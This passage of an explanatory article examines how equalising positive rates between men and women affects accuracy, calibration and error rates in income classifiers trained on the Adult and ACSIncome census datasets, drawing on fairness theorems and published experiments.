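Wilms and Heitz (2026) give the most general version in *Fairness vs Performance*, which covers every possible decision rule, any costs and benefits for the decision-maker, and many measures of fairness. They find that the best trade-offs always come from thresholds specific to each group, whether a designer alters the training data, the training process or the finished model's output. A more elaborate method therefore cannot beat well-chosen thresholds on the true probabilities, although it may produce better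 estimates of those probabilities. For some measures of fairness, such as equal precision, the best rule can favour people with lower probabilities over people with higher ones.

### Partial corrections and fixed budgets

Closing the last part of the gap usually loses the most accuracy. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves that the extra accuracy lost for each further reduction never falls as the gap shrinks, and Menon and Williamson prove a similar result. If scores are spread evenly around 0.5, moving a threshold twice as far changes twice as many labels and loses twice as much accuracy per label on average, so the total loss is four times as large. Closing half of the gap then loses only about a quarter as much accuracy as closing all of it. In the invented population, the loss instead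 rises linearly as the gap closes, because so many people have the same score.

Limiting the number of positive labels can increase the loss of accuracy. If the bank must make exactly 140 loans at equal rates, with a lottery among tied scores, the loss rises from 8 correct labels to an average of 9.5.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effect of such a limit using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They compared two rules that each detained 30% of defendants, one with a single risk threshold and one with equal detention rates for black and white defendants. Under equal rates, violent crime by released defendants was an estimated 9% higher, and 17% of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. These figures do not apply to income labels, but they show that the loss from such a limit can matter in practice.

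### A minimum set by the base rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a model labels men and women as high earners at the same rate, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. This limit applies to every model, however good, whereas the accuracy losses discussed so far depend on a particular model's scores.

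Suppose 30% of a group are high earners but the model labels only 20% of the group as high earners. At least 10% of the group must then have the wrong label, even if everyone labelled a high earner is one. A group's error rate is therefore never less than the difference between its base rate and its positive rate. If both sexes have the same positive rate, these two differences, and so the two error rates, add up to at least the difference between the base rates.

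In Adult, the base rates are 30.38% for men and 10.93% for women, so the error rates must add up to at least 19.45 percentage points. At least one sex must have an error rate of 9.7% or more. The sum counts both sexes equally, although there are twice as many men in the file, so the effect on overall accuracy depends on which sex has the errors. The table shows the results for a perfect predictor that has to label both sexes at the same rate:

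| Common positive rate | Men wrongly refused the label | Women wrongly given it | Share of all people mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.38% (men's base rate) | 0 | about 3,150 | 6.4% |
| 20% | about 3,390 | about 1,470 | 9.9% |
| 10.93% (women's base rate) | about 6,350 | 0 | 13.0% |

The lowest possible loss of accuracy is therefore about 6.4%. It comes from leaving every man's label alone and labelling about 3,150 more women as earning over $50,000, although none of them does. The advice to move both thresholds does not apply here. A perfect predictor has no borderline cases, so every changed label is an error, and changing labels only in the smaller group requires the fewest changes.

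Allowing some inequality lowers the minimum error. Zhao and Gordon show that any remaining gap in positive rates can be subtracted from the base-rate gap when calculating this minimum. A perfect predictor adjusted to only just meet the four-fifths rule in Adult would mislabel about 4.4% of all people. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) finds a related trade-off for the features a model extracts from its data, where the amount of predictive information a designer has to give up for more fairness also depends on the base-rate gap.

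### Why an imperfect model may lose less

The minimum of about 19.5 points applies to a model's total error after the correction, and a typical model already exceeds it before the correction. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on Adult without any correction, and its error rates for the two sexes added up to 27.5 points. The minimum therefore does not by itself require such a model to become less accurate.

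In the invented population, where the base rates are 27.5% and 13.7%, a perfect predictor would have to mislabel about 41 women to equalise the rates, which would reduce its accuracy from 100% to 95.4%. The imperfect model's accuracy drops only from 84.9% to 84.0%, though it is still much lower than the perfect predictor's. The drop is smaller because the scores of the men at 0.55 and the women at 0.4 are not far from 0.5, so many of their labels were already wrong.

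A small loss of accuracy doesn't show that a model is good. A model that labels nobody a high earner already has equal positive rates for men and women, so it loses nothing, but it is right about only 76% of the people in the Adult dataset. If a model is 85% accurate on Adult, the best correction reduces its accuracy by at most about 9 percentage points, because labelling nobody a high earner would equalise the rates and still be 76% accurate.

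Between these extremes, the loss of accuracy depends on how many people score close to the thresholds. Sakata and Fukuchi prove that relaxing a strict correction raises the expected number of correct labels by |2p − 1| for each person whose original label is restored. They use this result to design a training method that moves borderline scores towards the thresholds for equal rates. The method also rewards accurate prediction, because otherwise a model could make the loss look small by becoming less certain about everybody.

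Replacing the model may be better than correcting it. The theory describes the best trade-off possible with a given set of columns, and a real model may fall short of it. If it does, a different model trained on the same data could be both more accurate and closer to equal rates. Wilms and Heitz connect this to the legal duty to look for less discriminatory alternatives, since the best possible trade-off shows how much a model could be improved.

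### When the scores are wrong or the errors cost different amounts

These calculations treat a score as the true probability. Calibration within each sex is enough to find the best rule that uses only the score and the person's sex, but if women's scores were too low, the result would change. Suppose that 12 of the 20 women who score 0.4 are high earners, not 8. Labelling all 20 as high earners would then add four correct labels instead of losing four. This would offset the four lost among the men at 0.55, so Correction B would not reduce accuracy. If women's scores were too high, the correction would reduce accuracy by more than calculated. To measure the real loss, a designer therefore needs to check calibration for each sex separately, using people's actual incomes.

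The formula also gives both kinds of error equal weight, but a lender may not. If a false positive is three times as bad as a false negative, the best single threshold before any correction, c, is 0.75 instead of 0.5. Menon and Williamson show that, for any c, changing a label increases the expected loss in proportion to |p − c|. The two new thresholds lie on either side of c, and Zeng and colleagues show that the smaller group's threshold again moves further.

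In the invented population, a lender with a threshold of 0.75 would approve 60 men (10%) and 10 women (3.3%). Its cheapest way to equalise the rates is to approve the 10 women who score 0.6 and refuse 20 of the 60 men who score 0.9, chosen at random. Both rates are then 6.7%, half the rate in Correction B. Knowing which correction is most accurate therefore doesn't help this lender, because accuracy gives equal weight to two kinds of error that the lender weights differently.

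### What accuracy leaves out

Correction A produces only four fewer correct labels than correction B, but the two lead to different errors. Of the 206 high earners in the invented population, the model correctly labels 105 before any correction, 119 after A and 91 after B. Compared with the uncorrected model, A also wrongly labels 26 more people as high earners, while B wrongly labels six fewer. An employer looking for as many qualified people as possible might well prefer A despite its lower accuracy.

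Accuracy also doesn't measure what happens after the decision. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call their measure "immediate utility" because it leaves out the long-term and systemic effects of a rule. If more loans to women helped some of them start businesses and earn more, the base rates could change. A calculation that treats base rates as fixed leaves out that benefit, as well as any long-term harm from loans that people fail to repay.

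Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, makes a more basic objection. He argues that a model's accuracy is always measured against an outcome somebody chose, and that this outcome is often a poor substitute for what the decision-maker cares about. If the outcome is biased, a correction can reduce measured accuracy while improving the decisions. He concludes that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and cites the papers by Zhao and Gordon, Menon and Williamson, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues as examples of the claim he rejects.

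For example, a bank may use predicted income to decide who will repay a loan. Suppose that 14 of the 20 women who score 0.4 would repay, although only 8 of them are high earners, and that the share of men at 0.55 who would repay is the same as the share who earn more than $50,000. Lending to those women gives eight more correct decisions than refusing them, and refusing the men gives four fewer than lending to them. Correction B would make the bank's lending more accurate overall, despite making its income predictions less accurate.

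This does not refute the theorems, which apply to whatever outcome the model predicts. If the task is to predict who earned more than $50,000 in 1994, equal rates do require mistakes. Cofone also argues that many definitions of fairness, such as equal error rates, already include accuracy. He is right about those definitions, but equal positive rates do not include accuracy, because a model can satisfy them without predicting anything. His argument about the choice of outcome is stronger, but it needs evidence in each case. A designer chooses the offset to equalise the rates, not to undo a measured bias in the outcome, so the offset could correct too little or too much. To find out, the bank would need repayment records for men and women with similar scores.

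The 19.45-point gap between men's and women's base rates in the Adult dataset depends on the choice of $50,000 as the income threshold. A different threshold applied to the same incomes would give different base rates, and therefore a different minimum loss of accuracy.

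## What have experiments on census income data found?

In the most direct experiment on the Adult dataset, equalising the rates at which the model labelled men and women as high earners lowered accuracy by three to four percentage points. Fish, Kun and Lelkes (2016), in *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy*, kept the usual boundary for men and moved it for women until the rates matched. This is the same as adding an offset to every woman's score and keeping one threshold for both sexes. Later experiments suggest that the loss of accuracy depends a good deal on where the income threshold lies and how good the original model is.

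### Moving the boundary for women only

Fish and colleagues tested the shift on three kinds of model. With logistic regression, the shift lowers the score a woman needs to be classified as a high earner. The AdaBoost model takes a weighted vote among 20 simple rules, and the margin of the vote measures its confidence. A support vector machine draws a boundary between high and low earners, and a person's distance from the boundary measures its confidence.

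The shift changes a woman's label from low earner to high earner if the model's confidence in the original label was low enough. Changing these labels reduces expected accuracy the least. When the researchers plotted AdaBoost's confidence in its mistaken predictions on the Adult dataset, the values clustered around zero, which fits an expected accuracy loss of |2p − 1| for each changed label.

Each of the 10 experiments split the data at random into training, model-selection and test records, and used the score shift that exactly equalised the positive rates for men and women on the training records. On average, logistic regression's gap in positive rates fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.6, while its error rate rose from 14.8% to 18.0%. AdaBoost's gap fell from 18.6 points to 0.1, and its error rate rose from 15.3% to 18.2%. The support vector machine lost the most accuracy, with its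 error rate rising from 14.7% to 18.7% as its gap fell from 16.9 points to 0.4. The corrected gap had a standard deviation of about one point between experiments, so a lender that applied the method once could easily be that far from exact equality.

These figures suggest that roughly three-quarters of the women who gained the high-earner label were low earners. Women make up a third of the Adult data, so closing a gap of 19.7 points entirely by relabelling women means changing about 6.5% of all labels, or about 3,200 in the full dataset. If all of these women had been low earners, the error rate would have risen by 6.5 points. It rose by 3.2, which implies that about a quarter earned more than $50,000 and the other 2,400 or so were labelled wrongly.

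A better pair of thresholds would probably have lost less accuracy, because the most accurate rule raises the men's threshold as well as lowering the women's. The paper also lists an earlier decision-tree method with an error of 16.0% and a gap of 0.9 points, which suggests that a smaller loss was possible. Fish and colleagues copied this result from the earlier paper because they could not get the code, and they discounted it because its gap varied more between runs. That objection looks weak, since the gap's standard deviation was 1.5 points for the decision tree and 0.7 to 1.1 points for their own method.

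Experiments on census income data have also found that a designer could often close a substantial part of the gap before accuracy fell much. This agrees with the theory that closing the last part of the gap loses the most accuracy. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) gives another reason for this pattern. It proves that the best fair rule adds an offset for each group to the expected loss of each possible label, even when there are more than two labels. Errors in the estimated scores do more harm to this rule as the required equality becomes stricter. A real model, whose scores are never exactly right, can therefore lose more accuracy near exact equality than the theory predicts for perfect scores.

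### Giving the label to women at random

Fish and colleagues compared the shift with a remedy they considered obviously unfair. It keeps men's labels unchanged and relabels randomly chosen women from low earner to high earner until both sexes have the high-earner label at the same rate. With logistic regression on Adult, that means relabelling roughly one in five of the women the model labelled low earners. Another version changes women's labels at random in the training data and then trains the model as usual. The last column of the table gives the results of a further test, described below.

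| Treatment of the logistic regression | Gap (points) | Error | Resilience to random bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 14.8% | 46% |
| Shifted boundary for women | 0.6 | 18.0% | 54% |
| Random relabelling after training | 0.4 | 20.8% | 47% |
| Random relabelling of the training data | 2.6 | 18.1% | 43% |

Random relabelling after training gave an error of 20% to 21% and a gap of less than one point with all three kinds of model. With logistic regression, only about 4% of the women who gained the label through relabelling were high earners, by the same rough calculation as before.

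Random relabelling did better than several published methods. Learned fair representations, which re-encodes the records to hide each person's sex before training, had a reported error of 23.0%. That is hardly better than labelling nobody in Adult a high earner, which gives an error of about 24% and no gap between the sexes. Three other published methods had errors above 20%.

Fish and colleagues concluded that a method with a small gap and high accuracy is not necessarily fair. They compared random relabelling to closing a pay gap by giving raises to randomly chosen women, which makes average pay equal but has nothing to do with anyone's work. They also assumed that the recorded incomes are biased, in which case a model could be perfectly accurate only by reproducing the bias.

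On Adult, however, the two remedies do differ in accuracy, since random relabelling has an error rate almost three points higher than the shift. A German credit dataset of 1,000 people, in which they compared age groups, supports their conclusion better. With logistic regression, both remedies left a gap of about one point, and random relabelling had a slightly lower error rate, at 26.6% compared with 26.9% for the shift.

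### A test with invented discrimination

To tell such methods apart, Fish and colleagues proposed a test called resilience to random bias. It adds discrimination to the data on purpose and then checks whether a method can undo it:

1. Toss a coin for each person and record the result as a new column, which has nothing to do with income.
2. Treat everyone with tails as the protected group, and change 20% of that group's high earners to low earners in the data.
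3. Train and correct a model on the altered data.
4. Count how many of the protected group's original high earners the model labels correctly.

The uncorrected logistic regression found 46% of them. Random relabelling raised this only to 47%, while the shift raised it to 54%. AdaBoost gave similar results, with 44% before correction, 47% after random relabelling and 55% after the shift. The support vector machine did much worse, finding only 32% even with the shift. Fish and colleagues suggest it overfitted the invented bias.

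A model that labelled everybody a high earner would score 100% on this test, so the test is informative only for comparing methods that give the label to similar numbers of people. The shift and random relabelling do, so the shift's higher score means that it gave the label to more of the right people.

It also helped little on the German data, where it was most needed. Logistic regression scored 86% with random relabelling and 87% with the shift, and AdaBoost scored 86% with either. Fish and colleagues consider that dataset too small for firm conclusions. They also describe the test as a minimum requirement, since real discrimination is unlikely to be random. A method that passes could still fail where employers underpay women mainly in certain occupations.

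### How the income threshold changes the result

All of these results on Adult depend on an income threshold of $50,000. In 1994 the median income in the United States was $26,000, and Ding and colleagues calculated that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income overall and the 89th among women. Unlike Adult, the version they rebuilt from the original survey has exact incomes for its 49,531 records, so they could repeat the experiment at thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000.

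Each time, they trained an ensemble of decision trees and equalised the positive rates in three ways: re-encoding the data before training, adding a constraint during training, and adjusting the finished model. Equalising the rates lowered accuracy considerably more with an income threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. They do not report which groups this experiment compared, and several of their other experiments compare racial groups, so the size of the effect for men and women is uncertain.

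There are good reasons to expect the same pattern for the sexes. Few people of either sex earn above a line near the top of the income distribution, so the base rates can't differ as much there as they can near the middle. Labelling nobody a high earner is also a less accurate way to equalise outcomes when the line is near the middle. It is correct for 76% of people in Adult with the line at $50,000, but would be correct for only half with the line at the median. The loss of three to four points that Fish and colleagues measured is therefore probably smaller than it would have been with the line at a more typical income.

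But a lower income threshold does not always lead to a large loss of accuracy. Fish and colleagues also used a marketing survey of 3,653 single people to predict whether a household's income was above $25,000. The gap between men's and women's base rates was 9.8 points, about half the gap in Adult. Shifting the boundary reduced the support vector machine's gap from 5.5 points to 1.1 without any loss of accuracy. With AdaBoost, it reduced the gap from 9.7 points to 1.4 but raised the error by 3 points.

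### Newer data, other states and later years

Ding and colleagues built ACSIncome to replace Adult. Its data come from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. People must answer it by law. The national file for 2018 has 1,664,500 records with 10 columns, including age, schooling, occupation, marital status, hours, race and sex. ACSIncome keeps the $50,000 income threshold so that researchers can use it in place of Adult, but Ding and colleagues' software lets users choose another.

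Incomes above $50,000 were more common in 2018 than in 1994, so about 37% of the people in ACSIncome are high earners, compared with 24% in Adult. Labelling nobody a high earner is correct for 63.1% of the people in ACSIncome, while logistic regression is correct for 77.1% and an ensemble of decision trees for 79.7%. The best correction could therefore lower the trees' accuracy by up to 16.6 points, compared with about 9 points for a good model on Adult.

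The files cover every state and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018, so the researchers could test whether a result from one place or year holds in another. They trained a separate model for each state and then adjusted its thresholds to equalise the positive rates. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in some states and by almost five in others. A single figure for the loss, such as the one from Adult, can therefore be badly wrong for a particular lender's customers.

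Corrections also transferred poorly between states. A model whose thresholds equalised the rates for racial groups in one state could have a clear gap in another. Time mattered much less. A model trained and corrected on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate when applied to each year up to 2018, but the rates remained equal. However, four years is a short period, and it included no recession.

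They also compared one national correction with separate corrections for each state, this time for white and Black people. Correction reduced the national model's accuracy from 81.7% to 79.2% and its gap from 17.7 points to 0.3. The state models' overall accuracy fell from 82.8% to 80.2%, and their gap went from 16.9 points in favour of white people to 0.6 points in favour of Black people. Correction lowered accuracy by about two and a half points in both cases, so the state models were more accurate afterwards only because they were more accurate to begin with.

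### Whether more elaborate methods do better

Ding and colleagues conjectured that no method would beat adjusting the thresholds of the best available model on any of their datasets. André Cruz and Moritz Hardt tested a closely related claim in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, presented in 2024. They mainly studied equalising true and false positive rates across racial groups, so their results are indirect evidence about equalising positive rates between men and women.

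They argued that earlier comparisons had two flaws. Researchers often applied different methods to different underlying models, so a method could appear fairer or more accurate only because it started from a better model. Researchers also compared methods that had closed different shares of the gap. The comparison by Fish and colleagues has the first flaw, because they compared their own results with published figures for methods built on other models. This doesn't affect their figures for the shift, but it makes their ranking of the shift against those methods unreliable.

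Cruz and Hardt solved both problems by removing each model's correction before comparing it with others. They took a model trained to be fair and set the threshold for each group to make the model's labels as accurate as possible, which gave them the best uncorrected version of that model. They could then adjust any model's thresholds to leave a gap of a chosen size, and compare two methods at the same remaining gap.

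The study covered 11,000 models on six datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained 50 versions of each of 20 methods, which used four ordinary kinds of model, alone or combined with five techniques that change either the data or the training. They then took the most accurate model and varied its thresholds. On every dataset, at every size of gap, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others within the margin of error.

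On ACSIncome, the most accurate model was an ensemble of decision trees trained without any fairness technique, but on three of the other four census datasets, the most accurate model used one. Such techniques can apparently improve a model's scores in some cases, but adjusting the thresholds is still the best way to use those scores. One popular technique that adds constraints during training took about ten times as long as training the trees alone.

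Researchers have constructed examples in which adjusting thresholds does much worse than training a fair model directly. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of such cases in their data, but they tested only tables like Adult, not images or text. For tables, this is probably because ensembles of decision trees already produce scores close to the true probabilities, as the theory requires.

### Results from 2026

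Sakata and Fukuchi's comparison is more direct, because they used the Adult dataset, compared men with women and equalised positive rates. They tested one method that sets a threshold for each sex using the formula from the theory, three that build fairness into training, and their own, which trains a model to suit such thresholds. They ran each method five times at ten levels of strictness.

Each method's accuracy is plotted against its remaining gap, and the results are summarised by the area they cover, measured from the corner with the lowest accuracy and the largest gap. A larger area means the method offers better trade-offs between accuracy and equality. A second area, measured from the opposite corner, is larger when some of a method's results are poor.

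| Method | Area from worst corner (higher is better) | Area from best corner (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Their own method | 0.801 | 0.251 |
| Thresholds for each sex | 0.785 | 0.253 |
| FairBiNN, fairness in training | 0.755 | 0.351 |
| EPO, fairness in training | 0.724 | 0.480 |
| YOTO, fairness in training | 0.649 | 0.431 |

Simple thresholds therefore did better than all three methods that build fairness into training. The new method did slightly better than simple thresholds on the first measure, but its lead of 0.016 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.04 between runs. It also relies on thresholds for each sex. The areas depend on the range of results across all the methods, so they cannot be converted into percentage points of accuracy.

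Thresholds were also much quicker to adjust. Changing the strictness took about 0.02 seconds on Adult, whereas FairBiNN and EPO each had to be retrained, which took well over a minute. A bank that expects its rules to change might care more about this speed than about a small difference in accuracy.

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose scoring each person twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and using the average. On Adult, this reduced the gap with logistic regression from 18.7 points to 11.6 and lowered accuracy only from 84.6% to 84.3%. The gap fell much less with the other two models, from 18.5 to 16.5 points with XGBoost, a program that builds ensembles of decision trees, and from 19.3 to 18.4 with a random forest, another kind of ensemble.

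Averaging removes the direct effect of the sex column but leaves the effect of columns such as relationship and hours. It can still do more than deleting the sex column before training, because training without that column can increase the weights on the other columns to compensate. Averaging happens after training, so it leaves the other columns' weights unchanged.

Arévalo and Oliva also varied the threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 in 25 steps. Across the whole range, the averaged scores gave a smaller gap than the original scores, with similar accuracy when high and low earners counted equally. Averaging did not fully close the gap, so it cannot replace an offset when the aim is equal rates.

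They compared averaging with reject option classification, which changes labels near the threshold in favour of the disadvantaged group, much as the MathWorks function does. Reject option classification left a gap of less than five points with all three models, but accuracy fell by more than six points. Fish and colleagues had closed almost the whole gap on the same dataset while losing about half as much accuracy. Much of the loss was therefore probably avoidable and came from how the method chose which labels to change.

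### The results together

A positive gap in the table means that men (or white people, in the ACSIncome rows) have the higher positive rate. The ACSIncome rows show how large the loss can be on newer data, but they do not measure a correction by sex. Fish and colleagues reported the size of the gap after correction but not which sex it favoured.

| Dataset and groups | Model and correction | Source | Gap before and after (points) | Accuracy before and after |
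|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Logistic regression, shifted boundary for women | Fish and colleagues | 19.7 → 0.6 | 85.2% → 82.0% |
| Adult, sex | AdaBoost, shifted boundary for women | Fish and colleagues | 18.6 → 0.1 | 84.7% → 81.8% |
| Adult, sex | Support vector machine, shifted boundary for women | Fish and colleagues | 16.9 → 0.4 | 85.3% → 81.3% |
| Adult, sex | Logistic regression, averaged scores | Arévalo and Oliva | 18.7 → 11.6 | 84.6% → 84.3% |
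| Adult, sex | Random forest, averaged scores | Arévalo and Oliva | 19.3 → 18.4 | 84.1% → 84.5% |
| Adult, sex | XGBoost, averaged scores | Arévalo and Oliva | 18.5 → 16.5 | 86.9% → 86.8% |
| Adult, sex | Logistic regression, reject option | Arévalo and Oliva | 18.7 → 4.6 | 84.6% → 78.4% |
| Adult, sex | Random forest, reject option | Arévalo and Oliva | 19.3 → 4.7 | 84.1% → 77.4% |
| Adult, sex | XGBoost, reject option | Arévalo and Oliva | 18.5 → 4.9 | 86.9% → 80.5% |
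| ACSIncome, white and Black people | Decision trees, one national correction | Ding and colleagues | 17.7 → 0.3 | 81.7% → 79.2% |
| ACSIncome, white and Black people | Decision trees, separate state corrections | Ding and colleagues | 16.9 → −0.6 | 82.8% → 80.2% |

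## What happens to calibration and to error rates?

Accuracy weights all wrong labels equally, so it does not show whose labels are wrong or whether a score of 0.7 still means a 70% chance of being a high earner. Whether the score keeps that meaning depends on how a bank applies the correction. The bank can build the offset into the scores, or it can leave the scores alone and use a different cutoff for each sex. Both methods produce the same labels, but only the second keeps the scores calibrated.

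### When the offset becomes part of the score

Correction B subtracts 0.225 from every man's score. A man with a 70% chance of being a high earner gets a score of 0.475, while a woman with a 60% chance keeps hers of 0.6. If another department uses these scores to set interest rates, it will treat the man as the worse prospect.

The damage is easy to calculate. Let Y be 1 for a high earner and 0 for anyone else, so that the squared error of a score s is (Y − s)². After the bank subtracts b, the squared error is

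(Y − s + b)² = (Y − s)² + 2b(Y − s) + b²

If the original scores are calibrated, Y − s averages zero and the middle term disappears. The mean squared error for men therefore rises by exactly b². In the invented population, it goes from 0.122 to 0.173. Giving every man the same score of 0.275, the men's base rate, would produce an error of 0.199, so the offset removes about two thirds of the model's improvement over that constant score.

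Half of the men also end up with scores below zero. Rounding these up to zero reduces the increase in error from 0.051 to 0.027, but it gives 300 men no chance of being high earners when 15 of them are. Subtracting the equivalent amount from the log-odds adds less error, about 0.015, but the man with a 70% chance still gets a score of only 0.48.

A bank that wants to use a constant offset can reduce the added error by splitting the offset between the sexes. Subtracting 0.075 from men's scores and adding 0.15 to women's, with a common threshold of 0.5, gives the same labels as Correction B. This adds 0.011 to the mean squared error across the whole population, compared with 0.034 if the bank subtracts the whole offset from men's scores. No other split adds less error, but some scores still fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

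More elaborate adjustments can also break calibration. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, proves that if scores are calibrated within each group, the difference between the groups' average scores must equal the difference between their base rates. Any adjustment that narrows the difference in average scores therefore breaks calibration for at least one group. For example, matching the men's and women's whole score distributions by rank gives both groups in the invented population an average score of 0.229, although 27.5% of the men and 13.7% of the women are high earners.

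Loss of calibration also makes a correction easy to undo. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that when the same score means different things in two groups, whoever uses it has an incentive to treat the groups differently. A loan officer who knows about the offset can add 0.225 back to each man's score. An analyst who recalibrates the scores for each sex, which is routine maintenance, would undo the correction without meaning to.

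### When only the cutoffs differ

If the bank keeps the original scores and applies cutoffs of 0.575 to men and 0.35 to women, a score of 0.7 still means a 70% chance for everybody. What changes is the meaning of the label:

| | Precision, men | Precision, women | True positive rate, men | True positive rate, women | False positive rate, men | False positive rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
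| No correction | 75% | 75% | 54.5% | 36.6% | 6.9% | 1.9% |
| Correction A | 75% | 48.3% | 54.5% | 70.7% | 6.9% | 12.0% |
| Correction B | 85% | 57.5% | 41.2% | 56.1% | 2.8% | 6.6% |

Before any correction, three in four people with the label were high earners, among men and women alike. Under Correction A, fewer than half of the women with the label are high earners. Correction B lowers this share, the precision, less for women but raises it for men, so the gap in precision between the sexes is slightly larger than under A (27.5 percentage points against 26.7).

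Without a correction, a high-earning woman is less likely than a high-earning man to be labelled a high earner, and a low-earning woman is less likely than a low-earning man to get that label by mistake. Both corrections reverse both gaps. If the label decides who gets a loan, high-earning women can complain before the correction that the bank turns them down more often than high-earning men, and high-earning men can make the same complaint afterwards.

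The same pattern appears in real lending data. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* analyses 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, divided into four racial and ethnic groups. Among people who would not have defaulted, a single threshold made it much harder for black people to qualify for a loan than for white or Asian people. Setting the same approval rate for every group reversed that disadvantage.

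A simple identity limits what any choice of cutoffs can do:

positive rate × precision = true positive rate × base rate

For each group, precision times the positive rate equals the true positive rate times the base rate, because both products give the share of the group that the model correctly labels as high earners. Men's base rate in the invented population is about twice women's, so a designer who equalises the positive rates can't also equalise both precision and the true positive rates. If precision is equal, women's true positive rate must be about twice men's. If the true positive rates are equal, men's precision must be about twice women's.

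### The impossibility theorems

Equal error rates do not produce equal positive rates either. McNamara shows that if men and women have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, then

gap in positive rates = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in base rates

If a model had a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 7% for both sexes in the Adult dataset, the share of women it classified as high earners would be 10.3 percentage points lower than the share of men, or about 55% of the men's share.

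Two better-known theorems concern error rates, precision and calibration, and do not involve equal positive rates. They came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups.

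Both findings could be true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects them with an equation:

false positive rate = true positive rate × base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision

The uncorrected model in the invented population has a precision of 75% for both sexes, so the last factor is one third for both. The factor before it is 0.38 for men and 0.16 for women. Men's false positive rate is therefore 12.6% of their true positive rate, and women's is 5.3% of theirs, so the sexes cannot match on both false positive and false negative rates. In Chouldechova's data on COMPAS, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

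The equation has exceptions. If the base rates are equal, everything else can be equal too. If nobody gets the label wrongly, precision is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, which leaves the true positive rates free to match. (A label that is always wrong also escapes, but nobody would want it.)

Chouldechova also warns that calibrated scores do not guarantee equal precision, because precision depends on how the scores above the cutoff are distributed. In the invented population, men and women have equal precision at a cutoff of 0.5, but with the same scores and a cutoff of 0.6 for everybody, precision is 85% for men and 75% for women.

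Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- High earners have the same average score in both groups.
- Everyone else has the same average score in both groups.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" proves that three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement. Even for the three conditions to nearly hold, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal, and neither is true of the Adult income dataset.

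*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives a short geometric proof, which can also be followed by adding up scores. Calibrated scores add up to the number of high earners, so the scores of the 600 men total 165. A perfect model would give all of those points to the 165 high earners. The actual model gives them 91.65 points, an average of 0.556 each, and the other 73.35 go to low earners, an average of 0.169 each. Among women, the averages are 0.422 for high earners and 0.092 for low earners.

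If these averages were the same for both sexes, the average high earner would fall short of a full score by the same number of points in each sex, and the average low earner would hold the same number of points. Calibration requires the total shortfall among high earners to equal the total points held by low earners. Both sexes could meet this requirement only if they had the same ratio of high earners to low earners, which means equal base rates, or if the model were perfect, so that no points were missing.

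### Keeping calibration and one error rate

Pleiss and colleagues then tested whether a designer could keep the scores calibrated while meeting only one of the other two conditions. In their experiment on Adult, they required high-earning men and women to have the same average score. The model predicted less well for women, and Pleiss and colleagues assumed that it could not be improved without more data. The only remaining option was to make it worse for men, so they replaced the scores of randomly chosen men with the men's base rate.

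In the invented population, that would mean giving about 48% of the men a score of 0.275, whatever their schooling or occupation. High-earning men's average score would fall from 0.556 to 0.422, the same as high-earning women's. Low-earning men's average would rise from 0.169 to 0.219 while low-earning women's stayed at 0.092, so the gap between low-earning men and women would widen.

The same thing happened on Adult. Equalising the high earners' average scores widened the gap between the average scores of low-earning men and women, and overall error rose. No woman's score improved. Pleiss and colleagues prove that, given the models they started from, no other calibrated method could meet the condition with fewer errors. They also tried approximately matching the averages for both high and low earners, but the women's scores were then no longer calibrated.

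Women's scores can become more accurate even when calibration becomes less equal between the sexes. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) compares FairDream, a method that favours equal error rates, with an ordinary random forest. It finds that FairDream had a wider calibration gap between women and men, but its scores for women were closer to the true frequencies.

### Calibrated scores with adjusted labels

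Each theorem applies to a single output, so the theorems don't rule out combining calibrated scores with labels that have equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) prove in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that this combination is often possible with one cutoff for everybody, even when the base rates differ.

Their argument starts from a set of labels, which can come from calibrated scores with a common cutoff c if, in each group, the share of high earners is at least c among people with the label and below c among people without it. If everyone with the label gets a score equal to their group's precision, and everyone without it gets a score equal to the share of high earners among the unlabelled in their group, the scores are calibrated and the cutoff reproduces the labels.

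This condition applies to any labels, including Correction B's. We can give the men who score 0.4 or 0.55 a single score of 0.46, because 46 of these 100 men are high earners, and the 40 highest-scoring women a single score of 0.575, because 23 of them are high earners. Every score is then calibrated within each sex, and a common threshold of 0.5 produces exactly Correction B's labels. The mean squared error rises by 0.0025, less than a quarter of the increase from the best constant offset. Correction A would need a threshold no higher than 0.483, the precision of its label for women.

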